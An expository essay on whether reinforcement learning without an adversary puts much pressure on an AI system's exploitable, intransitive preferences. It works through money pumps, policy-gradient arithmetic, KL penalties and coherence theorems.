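# Reinforcement learning without adversaries as weak pressure against exploitable preferences

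## Money pumps, reinforcement learning and the missing exploiter

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent making it, that leaves the agent with what it started with, minus a payment. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to argue that rational preferences must be consistent. Some writers on artificial intelligence use the same argument to predict that capable AI systems will end up with consistent preferences, because a system with inconsistent ones would lose resources for nothing. This prediction requires some process that removes the inconsistency. For present-day systems, an obvious candidate is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Whether this training can remove inconsistent preferences depends in part on whether anything in it ever offers the system such trades.

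### Preferences and the pump

An agent strictly prefers A to B if it would choose A when it could have either. It weakly prefers A to B if it strictly prefers A or is indifferent between them. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, interprets preferences behaviourally, as dispositions to choose. This suits AI systems because it requires no assumptions about what goes on inside them.

The two axioms about preferences that matter most here are completeness and transitivity. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who cannot rank an apple against an orange, and still cannot when the apple comes with an extra penny, violates completeness, because an indifferent person would take the apple with the penny. Transitivity requires that if an agent weakly prefers A to B and B to C, it also weakly prefers A to C.

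Suppose an agent strictly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. These preferences violate transitivity, because the first two imply that it should like A at least as much as C. The agent holds A and 10 coins, and will pay 1 coin to swap what it holds for something it prefers. A trader who knows this makes three offers in turn.

| Offer | Why the agent accepts | What it then holds |
|---|---|---|
| Give up A and 1 coin, receive C | It prefers C to A | C and 9 coins |
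| Give up C and 1 coin, receive B | It prefers B to C | B and 8 coins |
| Give up B and 1 coin, receive A | It prefers A to B | A and 7 coins |

The agent is back where it began, minus 3 coins, and the trader can start again. If the agent values coins, it would have done better by its own standards to refuse every offer. Any strict ranking of the three items would have stopped the pump, so the argument doesn't settle which item the agent ought to like best. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles about AI and mathematics, describes the same cycle with pizza toppings and points out that three toppings have six possible strict rankings.

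The trader is an exploiter, a party that adapts its offers or moves to an agent's weaknesses and gains from the agent's losses. Preferences are exploitable if they would lead an agent to accept a series of trades that ends in a sure loss.

Such preferences can arise from ordinary reasoning. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a scholar in 1955 choosing among three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The scholar cares more about rank than about a small difference in pay, but less about rank than about a large difference in pay. The scholar therefore prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. A dean who takes a $20 bribe for each change of contract can lead the scholar through three changes and back to the original contract, $60 poorer.

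In both examples the victim treats each offer as though it were the last. An agent that knows all three offers in advance can reason backwards. It would accept the third, so accepting the second really means ending up with A and fewer coins; it prefers C to that, and it stops after one swap. Foresight therefore blocks the standard pump. Gustafsson's answer is to rearrange the offers:

- The exploiter first proposes that the agent pay 1 coin and keep A, which ends the dealing.
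- If the agent refuses, the exploiter offers B for A.
- If it refuses again, the exploiter offers C for A.

At the last offer, the agent would take C. At the middle offer, it is therefore effectively choosing between B and C, and would take B. So at the first offer it is choosing between A minus a coin and B, and it pays the coin, although it could have kept A for free by refusing every offer. The pump works on an agent with perfect foresight, but someone had to arrange the offers in this order to fit the agent's particular preference cycle.

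A Dutch book, the equivalent of a money pump for beliefs, is a set of bets at an agent's own stated odds that loses the agent money whatever happens. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent gives both a statement and its denial a probability of 0.51, so it will pay $1.02 for two bets that together are certain to return exactly $1.

### The argument that capable AI will avoid such losses

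Completeness and transitivity belong to a set of four axioms; the other two, continuity and independence, concern gambles. An agent whose preferences satisfy all four behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, a result that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. Expected utility is an average of how much the agent wants each possible outcome, weighted by how probable it thinks the outcome is. For an act *a* and possible states of the world *s*,

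EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) · U(*s*, *a*),

where Cr is the agent's degree of belief in the state and U the utility of what the act brings about in it. Bales gives the same arithmetic in money: a fair coin that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3. The "as if" is important. An agent can fit the formula without storing a utility function or calculating anything of the sort.

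The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro brought this theory into the discussion of advanced AI. "The Basic AI Drives" (Omohundro, 2008) argues that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as utility functions and try to approximate rational economic behaviour. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, Omohundro argues that an agent that does not act as an expected-utility maximiser can lose resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy. Omohundro adds that other agents have an incentive to find and exploit such flaws, so markets push their participants towards rationality, and competition between species has a similar effect in evolution.

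Omohundro acknowledged in the same talk that economics and evolution act only on behaviour that competitors are currently exploiting. In an earlier talk, Omohundro (2007) had used this point to explain why people do well in situations that arose often in their evolutionary past but make systematic mistakes in new ones. He expected more of AI because, he argued, a system that can inspect and rewrite itself will look for every possible vulnerability and remove those that don't take too many resources to fix. So even the original argument needed the system's own foresight as well as outside pressure.

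In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, gives a version that relies less on self-modification. His agent takes three taxi rides at $50 each between San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley, and ends up where it started, $150 poorer. Yudkowsky argues that strong and general optimisation of any kind should remove behaviour that is plainly worse than an easily available alternative. The agent or its programmers may notice the waste, or "a policy reinforcement learner would be reinforced" for dropping the behaviour. No one has to aim at rationality as such, as long as particular cases produce visible losses. A companion essay, Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, supplies the remaining premise that any AI powerful enough to matter will either have undergone such optimisation already or will apply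 it to itself.

Yudkowsky expects only that people will be unable to name in advance a specific inconsistency that leaves a highly optimised agent worse off. He does not expect perfect consistency, which would take too much computation.

Bales reduces this family of arguments to two main premises. The first is that an agent that violates any of the four axioms can be led through a series of trades to a guaranteed loss, though philosophers disagree about which axioms this holds for. Training is relevant to the second premise, which is that advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way.

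### How reinforcement learning works

The rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes is its policy. In current systems the policy is a neural network, whose adjustable numbers fix how probable each action is in each situation. Training proceeds in episodes. An episode might be one game of chess, or one attempt by a language model to repair a faulty program. At each step the policy selects an action, the environment changes in response, and a scoring rule produces a number, the reward. In chess the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for everything else; for the program it might depend on whether a set of tests passes. The total over the episode is the return:

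R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T,

where T is the number of steps. (Many methods count later rewards slightly less.) After a batch of episodes the training algorithm updates the network. In the simplest methods, actions from episodes with better-than-average returns become more probable and actions from episodes with worse-than-average returns become less so. Then the new policy plays another batch, and the cycle repeats, often for millions of episodes.

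The algorithm updates the policy from the actions it took and the returns that followed, without checking it against the axioms of rational choice. If an episode contains the three swaps from the table and each coin paid counts as a reward of −1, a policy that accepts all three swaps has a return of −3 and one that refuses every offer has a return of 0, so the update favours refusal. If the trader is removed and everything else stays the same, the two policies have the same return. The policy with the cyclic preference is still disposed to accept those swaps, but nothing in the data distinguishes it from the other policy.

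### From a possible loss to an actual one

A money-pump argument about rationality requires only that a loss be possible. Gustafsson says it does not matter how likely an agent is to meet a money pump, because if some possible situation would force an agent with certain preferences to choose irrationally, those preferences are irrational in every situation. We cannot use that principle to make predictions about a trained network, because training updates depend on episodes that took place.

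The disputed step is the inference from "someone could exploit this agent" to "someone does exploit it during training, and training corrects it". For the second claim to be true, the environment must offer trades in an order that matches the agent's preference cycle, the policy must accept them, and the reward must reflect the loss. The difference in return must also be large enough, and occur often enough, to change the policy despite everything else that training rewards.

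Philosophers have discussed this gap in the debate over Dutch books. Susan Vineberg stresses in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that a "sure loss" occurs only if the parties place and settle the bets. An agent with inconsistent probabilities may never meet a clever bookmaker, or may decline to bet. A confused bookmaker might take the wrong side of every bet and give the agent a sure gain.

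Bales applies the point to AI. He argues that immunity to purely hypothetical exploitation brings no benefit, and that real exploitation plausibly requires other agents who know the system's preferences, want to exploit them and have the means. For example, an agent can profit from an AI's odd preferences about a rare mineral only if it has some of the mineral. The effort of making preferences consistent could also go into something else, such as understanding financial markets better, where uninformed people lose money however consistent their preferences are.

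Bales draws a loose analogy with company boards. Many boards decide by majority vote, and majority preferences can be cyclic even when each member's preferences are consistent. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board has exactly the cycle in the table. Firms face fierce competition, yet voting survives, presumably because rivals seldom manage to exploit the cycles or because voting has advantages that outweigh them. A board is not a trained network, but in this case strong pressure to perform has left an exploitable structure in place.

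Yudkowsky's essay allows for the same possibility. He writes that there would be a loophole in the argument if some kind of optimisation were enough to produce a very capable agent but sure to overlook a particular inconsistency. He adds that the agent's own later reasoning would also have to tolerate the inconsistency, or the agent would modify itself to remove it. This claim about self-correction is separate from any hypothesis about training, and it is contested. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro on the forum LessWrong, objects that the expected-utility theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximiser. Bales also finds it unclear whether advanced systems would modify themselves for this purpose.

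Exploitable preferences can also cause losses without an exploiter. Omohundro's traveller wastes fuel even though nobody profits from it, and a training environment could penalise that waste without containing an adversary. Bales accepts that such losses can occur but thinks they justify only a limited immunity, because chance events expose only some exploitable preferences, whereas an adversary can target any of them.

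Much of the experimental evidence on exploiters in training comes from games, where a policy is called "exploitable" if a good enough opponent can beat it. Preferences, by contrast, are exploitable if the agent would accept trades that guarantee it a loss. A poker program can consistently prefer more chips to fewer and still play in a way that a careful opponent can exploit. Results from games therefore apply to money pumps by analogy. They show which weaknesses training removes when something in the environment is searching for them, and which remain when nothing is.

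How much pressure does reinforcement learning put on exploitable preferences when no one in the training environment is trying to exploit the learner? How does that compare with the pressure from self-play, adversarial training or a trader looking for sure profits?

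## How a loss during training acts on an exploitable preference

Take again the agent whose preferences run in a circle, A over B over C over A, and that pays 1 coin for each swap. For reinforcement learning to weaken the cycle, four things have to be true:

- A, B and C occur in the training episodes.
- The agent receives the offers in the losing order: C for A, B for C, A for B. It would decline the same swaps in reverse, so a trader who offers them the wrong way round does it no harm.
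- The fees lower the reward.
- The policy sometimes refuses, so that the algorithm has refusals to reinforce.

All four can be read off the policy gradient, the update rule behind most current methods. Write θ for the network's adjustable numbers, hₜ for everything the agent has observed up to step t, and aₜ for the action it takes there. The algorithm changes θ in the direction

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) · (R − R̄) ],

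where J is the expected return, R the return of one episode and R̄ the average return. The term ∇ log π is the change to the network that would make the action just taken more probable. The bracket fixes how strongly to apply that change, and whether to apply it or its opposite.

Whether the offers occur, and in what order, matters because E is an average over the episodes that the policy and the environment actually produce. A sequence of offers that never comes up adds nothing to it. The fees affect R only if the reward counts coins; otherwise, accepting and refusing have the same return. Refusals matter because R̄ is the average return. If the policy pays 3 coins in nearly every episode, R̄ is about −3, and the bracket is close to zero in those episodes.

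Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a formula that puts a size on this for a single choice. An option's advantage is its reward minus the policy's average reward. Under idealised, noise-free training, the log-odds of one option against another change at a rate equal to the first option's probability times its advantage, minus the same product for the second. Suppose that accepting a losing swap costs c, that refusing costs nothing, and that the policy refuses with probability q. The average reward is −c(1 − q), so refusing has an advantage of c(1 − q) and accepting has one of −cq. If the offer comes up in a fraction u of episodes, the log-odds of refusing rise at the rate

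u · [q · c(1 − q) + (1 − q) · cq] = 2 · u · c · q(1 − q).

Training leaves the cycle unchanged if u, c or q is zero. u is zero if the offer never comes in the losing order, c is zero if the reward doesn't include the fee, and q is zero if the policy never refuses. With u and c both equal to 1, the rate is 0.5 for a policy that refuses half the time and about 0.02 for one that refuses once in a hundred offers, so most of the training time passes while refusals are still rare. A policy that starts at one refusal in a thousand offers takes about nine times as long to reach one in two as a policy that starts at one in a hundred.

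### When the policy almost never refuses

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) shows how demanding the need for refusals can be, although its experiment doesn't involve trading. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million puzzle games in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. If the lock changes 5% of the time, switching to the hammer is the better bet after two failures with the key. By controlling the training games, the researchers could set how often a model tried this switch before reinforcement learning began.

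They then used GRPO, a common algorithm in which the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If every attempt in a group fails, every advantage is zero, so the group produces no update. In our example, this happens when every attempt in a group pays all three fees.

None of 90 training runs learned the switch when it appeared in at most 1 in 232 such decisions in the original games. Reinforcement learning cut the switch's small initial probability by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept earning rewards. The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won predicted whether a run would learn the switch. A run had a one-in-ten chance of learning it with about 10 such groups, even odds with about 35, and a nine-in-ten chance with about 80. These thresholds come from one synthetic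 world and models of at most 85 million parameters, so they can't be assumed to hold in a trading environment. Whether a switch was too rare to learn also depended on the amount of training. With four to eight times the original budget, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned with the original budget.

A habit of accepting can also become stronger when accepting loses no reward. Suppose a policy accepts a swap with probability 0.6, refuses with probability 0.3 and produces unreadable output with probability 0.1. Accepting and refusing both earn 1, and unreadable output earns 0. The average reward is 0.9, so accepting and refusing have the same advantage, 0.1. By the formula of Sinha and colleagues, the log-odds of accepting over refusing still rise, at a rate of 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, because the policy accepts more often and so acceptance is reinforced more often. Training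 without an exploiter can therefore strengthen the disposition that a later exploiter would use.

Developers can also supply the missing refusals through supervised training. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, studied inputs on which a model's outputs all earn roughly the same poor reward, and found that a short phase of supervised training on examples of good outputs helped most. On some datasets, examples for 1% of the inputs were enough for later reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached with examples for all of them. But to use this method on a preference cycle, a developer has to know which trades the model should refuse, and identifying those trades is most of what an exploiter has to do.

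### What random offers cost

Now suppose the policy sometimes refuses offers and the reward counts the fees. How much does an agent with cyclic preferences lose if the offers come at random?

Suppose there are n items, and an agent has cyclic preferences over three of them: it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It also prefers each of these three to all the rest. The agent holds one of the three and pays a fee f for any swap to an item it prefers. An exploiter offers the one item the agent will pay for in every round, so the agent loses f per round. A random process offers one of the n − 1 items the agent does not hold, each with equal probability. The agent will pay for only one of these (if it holds A, it will pay for C and decline everything else), so its expected loss is f/(n − 1) per round. With 101 items, that is a hundredth of its loss to the exploiter, and a full trip round the cycle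 takes 300 rounds on average instead of three.

The gap is wider if the agent prefers some items to everything in the cycle. Suppose there are m such items, ranked consistently among themselves. Once the agent gets one, it never returns to the cycle. While it is in the cycle, it would accept m + 1 of the possible offers. One moves it a step round the cycle, and the other m take it out. On average it takes 1/m steps round the cycle before it leaves, so its expected loss from these steps is at most f/m, however long the episode lasts. (It also pays for the better item, but it consistently prefers that item to what it gave up.) An exploiter never offers the better items, so it collects f in every round.

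| | Exploiter | Random offers |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle at the top of 101 items: expected loss per round | f | f/100 |
| Ten better items, f = 1, 100 rounds: expected loss from the cycle | 100 | 0.1 |

The 0.1 in the table assumes 101 items, though after 100 rounds the agent has almost certainly left the cycle. A completed money pump is rarer than the average loss suggests. To complete the cycle once, the agent must receive three cycle offers before any of the better ones, which has probability (1/11)³, or once in 1,331 episodes.

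These figures hold only when there are many items. With only three, a random offer is the tempting one half the time, and the agent loses an average of f/2 per round, which is hardly a weak signal. The model also makes every offer equally likely, whereas a real environment might present three options in a regular order. But chance does not favor the losing order, and it produces that order less often as the number of options grows.

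### Why small losses teach little

A loss of 0.1 per episode is still a loss, and one might expect enough training to remove it. The difficulty is that the return also varies for other reasons. If it varies with a standard deviation of s, the average over N episodes has an error of about s/√N. To detect a difference of d between accepting and refusing, the algorithm needs this error to be about as small as d, and so needs on the order of

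N ≈ (s/d)²

episodes. The analysis in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018) has the same structure. There, variation in rewards that have nothing to do with the decision lowers the ratio of signal to noise in the policy gradient, and averaging over S episodes raises the ratio only S-fold.

The number of episodes needed to detect a loss is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a loss a thousand times smaller takes a million times as many episodes, except that detection always takes at least one. In the example with ten better items, suppose the rest of the task makes returns vary by 10. Random offers lose the agent 0.1 coins per episode on average, so this loss takes about (10/0.1)² = 10,000 episodes to detect. The exploiter's 100 coins are detectable in a single episode.

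For a task graded pass or fail that the model passes half the time, s is 0.5. A loss of 0.01 then takes about 2,500 episodes to detect, which is few for a large training run. But only episodes in which the losing offer occurs count, and the policy must refuse the offer in some of them and accept it in others. If the offer occurs in one episode in a thousand and the policy refuses it one time in a hundred, detection takes roughly 250 million episodes. This order-of-magnitude estimate ignores anything the network learns from similar situations.

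Razin and colleagues prove a related result for language models. For any given input, the size of the expected gradient is at most proportional to the 2/3 power of the reward's standard deviation. The gradient is therefore close to zero when all of the model's likely outputs earn nearly the same reward, even if a much better output exists. They note that this is likely when training tries to reverse a model's existing behaviour. In three of the seven text-generation datasets they studied, a considerable share of inputs had near-zero gradients for this reason, and reinforcement learning did little for those inputs.

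Small losses may be hardest to remove late in training. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, calculated the gradient estimate's noise-to-signal ratio in several control problems and found that it typically rises as the policy nears an optimum. A competent policy that still loses a few coins to a rare cycle is near an optimum, though nobody has done the calculation for such a policy.

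Many versions of GRPO divide each advantage by the standard deviation of rewards within the group. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, seven accept a swap with a fee of 0.01 and earn 0.99, and one refuses and earns 1.00. After the division, the refusal has an advantage of about 2.65 and each acceptance one of about −0.38, the same as if the fee had been 1. So a tiny loss can produce a full-sized update against accepting, provided that nothing else distinguishes the attempts. The division also magnifies any other differences in reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that dropping the division improved results where rewards were noisy and finely graded, and *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things equal, the minimum noise in the normalised update grows as the spread of rewards shrinks.

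The other complication is that small differences add up. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a forum post, points out that many policy-gradient methods can make any number of updates from one kind of event. If refusing is always slightly better and the policy gets the offer often enough, the odds of refusing can keep growing without limit. The noise argument is therefore about how long correction takes, and it doesn't show that a small loss would survive endless training.

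### The penalty for leaving the starting point

Some training recipes do impose a limit of that kind. They subtract from the objective a penalty of weight b on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, set out what the best policy looks like under the usual form of this penalty. For two outputs whose rewards differ by d,

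new odds = reference odds × exp(d/b).

If the reference model accepts a losing swap 99 times in 100 and the loss is worth 0.01, the outcome depends almost entirely on b:

| Weight b | Factor exp(0.01/b) | Refusals at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 1.1% |
| 0.04 | 1.28 | 1.3% |
| 0.01 | 2.72 | 2.7% |
| 0.001 | about 22,000 | 99.6% |

With the heaviest penalty in the table, the agent would still accept almost every time, even after perfect training. Under the same penalty, a loss of 1 would cut the odds of accepting by a factor of about 22,000. The penalty therefore preserves the agent's willingness to accept the small losses of chance encounters, but not the large losses that an exploiter inflicts.

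But this argument needs a heavy penalty, and heavy penalties are not typical. GX-Chen and colleagues call 0.001 a commonly used weight, and at that weight the swap almost disappears at the optimum. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent recipes, including those for the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models, omit the penalty. However, *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model, reports that training collapsed without it. For most current systems, the scarcity of losing offers and of refusals is probably a better reason than the KL penalty to expect a cycle to survive.

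### What a consistent reward guarantees

An inconsistent preference can survive training even though the reward is consistent. Returns are numbers, so preferences that rank outcomes by return cannot form a cycle. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of all goals and purposes as the maximisation of expected total reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly when this is true. A set of preferences over histories of observations and actions corresponds to an ordinary reward, which depends only on the latest step, if and only if it satisfies completeness, transitivity, independence, continuity and a fifth axiom. The fifth concerns how much a preference between two futures counts once some event has come before them. A cyclic goal violates transitivity, so it cannot be written as a reward.

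An optimal policy never goes round a cycle of trades that loses reward in a situation it actually meets, provided that refusing the trades doesn't affect what happens afterwards. Suppose a policy sometimes starts with A, accepts three offers that cost it 3 coins in fees, and ends up with A again. A policy that refused those offers but otherwise acted the same would get a return 3 higher in those episodes and the same return in all others, so the original policy was not optimal.

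Training guarantees nothing about how a policy behaves in situations it doesn't meet. With no trader in training, a policy that would accept every offer can be just as optimal as one that would refuse them all. The situations a policy meets also depend on its own behaviour. An agent that has learned to walk away from traders receives no offers, so how it would have responded to them no longer affects its return.

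The guarantee also concerns the goal that the designer has set, which may not match the learner's preferences. Bowling and colleagues treat separately the case in which one party holds the preferences and another does the learning. If the reward doesn't count something that an agent would go out of its way to get, the agent can waste it without changing the return.

The philosopher Mitchell Barrington uses this gap in *Absolutist AI* (2023), which proposes training systems with absolute constraints, such as a ban on any act that carries more than a certain risk of killing someone. Such a system violates the sure-thing principle, a close relative of the independence axiom, so the usual arguments suggest that someone could lead it into outcomes worse than others it could have had. Barrington argues that whether training would erode the constraint depends on the reward. For example, if a painkiller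 cures a headache but has a 50% chance of killing the patient, a designer can penalise the system for prescribing it even when it works. Under such a reward, a system that keeps to its constraint in a money-pump situation loses no reward, so training does not push it to change.

The argument is theoretical, and it assumes that the designer can specify the penalty correctly and that the system learns it. But training penalises only what lowers the reward, whether or not those assumptions hold. This also applies to inconsistencies that no one intended. If an agent has cyclic preferences among three writing styles and the grader scores all three alike, training does not penalise switching between them unless the reward includes a penalty for the time or effort involved.

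### Refusing a trade and revising a preference

Suppose the offers come in the losing order, the reward counts the fees, and the policy refuses often enough to learn. The update then makes refusal more probable in those situations, but the agent may still prefer C to A.

Several different changes to the network would raise the return equally:

- It could come to prefer A to C, which would leave the consistent ranking A, B, C.
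- It could stop paying for swaps of any kind.
- It could learn to recognise a trader who keeps coming back.
- It could refuse one of the three swaps and go on accepting the other two, since one refusal is enough to break the circuit.

Only the change of ranking makes the agent's preferences transitive. To tell it apart from the others, one would have to offer the agent each pair of items for free, in a setting unlike the training episodes, and see whether it still picks A over B, B over C and C over A.

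The update rule does not favour correcting the cyclic preference over learning to refuse trades. The rate worked out above contains the factor 1 − q, the probability of accepting, so the pressure fades as refusals become common. Whichever change comes first removes the loss, and with it the pressure for further change. If the network learns caution about fees before it learns a new ranking, the cycle remains but no longer produces losses in the training data.

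An agent trained against 1-coin fees may refuse them and still pay a tenth of a coin for the same swap. A trader who charges that little makes 0.3 coins per circuit and can repeat the circuit as often as the agent allows. If each episode contains the same number of swaps, the loss per episode is a tenth as large, so training needs about a hundred times as many episodes to remove it.

But a network may learn something broader than the training episodes require. In the puzzle experiment, most runs that learned to switch tools learned to do so for all nine test rules at once. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on a particular obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. If trading works the same way, a modest number of losing trades could teach an agent never to pay for something it has just paid to give up, and that habit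 would protect it against pumps built from items it had never traded. The agent would still have cyclic preferences, but they would be much harder to exploit.

It is unclear how far to expect this. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that the skill spread because all the rules in their world shared one pattern, an obstacle with a usual tool and an alternative, but they have not looked inside the models to check. A series of swaps with a visible fee has a similar common pattern. There may be no common pattern that a network would pick up when a preference cycle appears in one agent's choice of job contract and in another's choice of which bug to fix first.

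## Losses that arise without an exploiter

Some inconsistencies reduce an agent's reward in ordinary episodes, with no trader present and no special order of offers. The clearest cases involve a limited resource, such as money, time or computing power, that the agent has to divide between several uses.

### Paying different prices for the same thing

In the Arbital essay that contains the pizza example, Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant for one child costs $1 million. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three lives. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down ten such machines, he spends $1 million to save one life when the same money would have saved thirty, at about $33,000 each.

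Whenever Robert's choices imply two different prices for a life, he can save more lives by moving money from the expensive option to the cheap one. So if he is already saving as many as possible, some single price must fit his choices. For example, he might take every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and refuse every option that costs more. He doesn't need to have this number in mind or care about money for its own sake. The price exists because he could have spent each dollar on something else.

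The rule is exact only if the options are small compared with the budget. Robert can't buy a $200 million programme that saves 100,000 lives, although it costs only $2,000 per life. With $4 million left, he may have to save 8 lives for $4 million because he can't afford to save 15 for $5 million.

If Robert cares more about some lives than others, the number of lives saved no longer measures his success. Yudkowsky makes the argument for such cases with an example about trading fruit. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she is 3 apples worse off however much she values an orange. Her trading partners gained, but they needn't have known anything about her preferences. When Robert overpays to save a life, it's possible that nobody gains.

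The same thing can happen in training. Suppose a language model has ten tool calls, such as searches or test runs, to divide between two subtasks, fixing a program and documenting it. The first call on each subtask earns 10 points of reward, the second 9, and so on down to 1 for the tenth. The model gives seven calls to whichever subtask the request mentions first and three to the other.

| Division of calls | Points from the larger share | Points from the smaller share | Total |
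|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 6 and 4 | 45 | 34 | 79 |
| 7 and 3 | 49 | 27 | 76 |
| 8 and 2 | 52 | 19 | 71 |

Over two episodes, one for each order in which the subtasks are mentioned, the model earns 76 points for fixing and 76 for documenting. An even split would earn 80 for each. The model therefore does worse on both subtasks, and no weighting would justify its choices.

This loss is much easier to detect than the losses from random offers. If the rest of the task makes returns vary by 10 points, detecting a loss of 4 per episode takes about (10/4)², or roughly six episodes, compared with 10,000 for the random offers that cost 0.1 coins. The policy must still try a more even division sometimes, but a model that samples its actions will probably do so by chance.

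Smaller inconsistencies cause disproportionately small losses, because the loss in the table is the square of the distance from an even division. A model that divides its calls 6 and 4 loses only 1 point, and detecting that loss takes about 100 episodes. Halving the distance cuts the loss to a quarter, which takes sixteen times as many episodes to detect.

The policy becomes consistent here because the reward has a single exchange rate between the subtasks and training moves the policy towards it. Training doesn't act on consistency itself. A model that always gave seven calls to fixing would be perfectly consistent, but it would lose the same 4 points if the reward counted both subtasks equally.

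### A theorem without trades

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, make a similar argument without prices. They consider a deterministic Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action together determine the next state. The agent earns reward only for the state at the final time.

Suppose an agent can move between any two of three rooms at every step, but its policy is always to stay where it is. Staying in a room is optimal only if that room is at least as valuable as the other two, so the policy can be optimal everywhere only if all three rooms are equally valuable. If the rooms are worth 0, 1 and 2, and the agent starts in each equally often, it earns an average of 1 by staying put and could earn 2 by always going to the best room.

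The general proof works backwards from the end. The value of a state S at time t is the value of the best final state that the agent can reach from it:

V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1),

where S′ ranges over the states it can reach in the next step. Suppose a policy moves to A on one occasion and to B on another, although it could have reached either both times. For the first choice to be optimal, A must be worth at least as much as B, and for the second, B must be worth at least as much as A. They are therefore worth the same, and so are the final states to which they lead under the policy. If enough conflicting choices link the final states together, every final state must have the same value. The theorem states that these are exactly the policies that no unequal set of values could make optimal.

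The same inequalities apply to a preference cycle. A policy that chooses A over B, B over C and C over A can be optimal only if all three are worth the same.

The agent that stays put never accepts a trade, so no money pump works on it, but it can still miss half the available reward. An environment without an exploiter can therefore penalise behaviour that an exploiter could not profit from. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence, which here means that choices are consistent with some set of values over final states, isn't really about trades or adversaries.

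*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* acknowledges that its result depends on restrictive assumptions. If rewards before the final state could take any value, any policy would be optimal for some choice of rewards. The proof also fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in. A reader replying on LessWrong objects that the result assumes the agent has utilities over outcomes, and asks why we should expect that of a superintelligence. This objection matters less for reinforcement learning, because the designer assigns the values to outcomes. A coding task whose reward depends only on the final tests has much the same form as the theorem's setting, except that the agent is uncertain about its state.

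But the theorem requires more of an optimal policy than training does. The policy must make the best choice in every state at every time, including states the agent never enters. If every episode starts in the best room, a policy that stays there earns as much reward as any other, whatever it would do in the other rooms. Wentworth and Lorell also extend the theorem to policies that fall short of the optimum by at most a small amount ε. Such a policy can still make conflicting choices between states whose values differ by no more than about ε. So under the theorem, a policy trained without adversaries can be nearly optimal and still have many inconsistencies, as long as they rarely come up or lose little reward.

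### A force of unknown strength

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, treats coherence arguments as describing incentives. An agent has a reason to change preferences that lead it to waste what it values. Designers have a reason to build less wasteful agents, selection processes tend to favour such agents, and consistent agents have an advantage in competition. Grace calls the combined effect a force for coherence, which pushes agents towards maximising expected utility. Reinforcement learning is one selection process that could exert this force.

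Her example is an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes. It then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings, so it pays $6 for a membership whose extra classes it cannot attend. If the gym published one price list for everybody, it hasn't adapted its offers to the assistant's weaknesses and isn't an exploiter.

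An outside observer can always invent a preference that fits this behaviour, for example that the assistant enjoys agreeing to things. Grace replies that the force acts on the preferences an agent really has, so an assistant that prefers keeping the money has a reason to change. In training, the reward plays a similar role to those preferences. If it counts the user's money, wasting the dollar lowers the return, however an observer explains the behaviour.

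Grace thinks that an agent under this pressure would usually end up close to where it started. For example, one indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between 10 and 15 blue balls would probably settle on a price of about 12. But she concedes, "We don't know how strong such forces are". After hundreds of thousands of years, people still violate expected utility theory in well-known ways. She adds that this is weak evidence about AI, since computers have quickly learned to do things that took people that long, and the strength of the force depends on how hard it is to reform.

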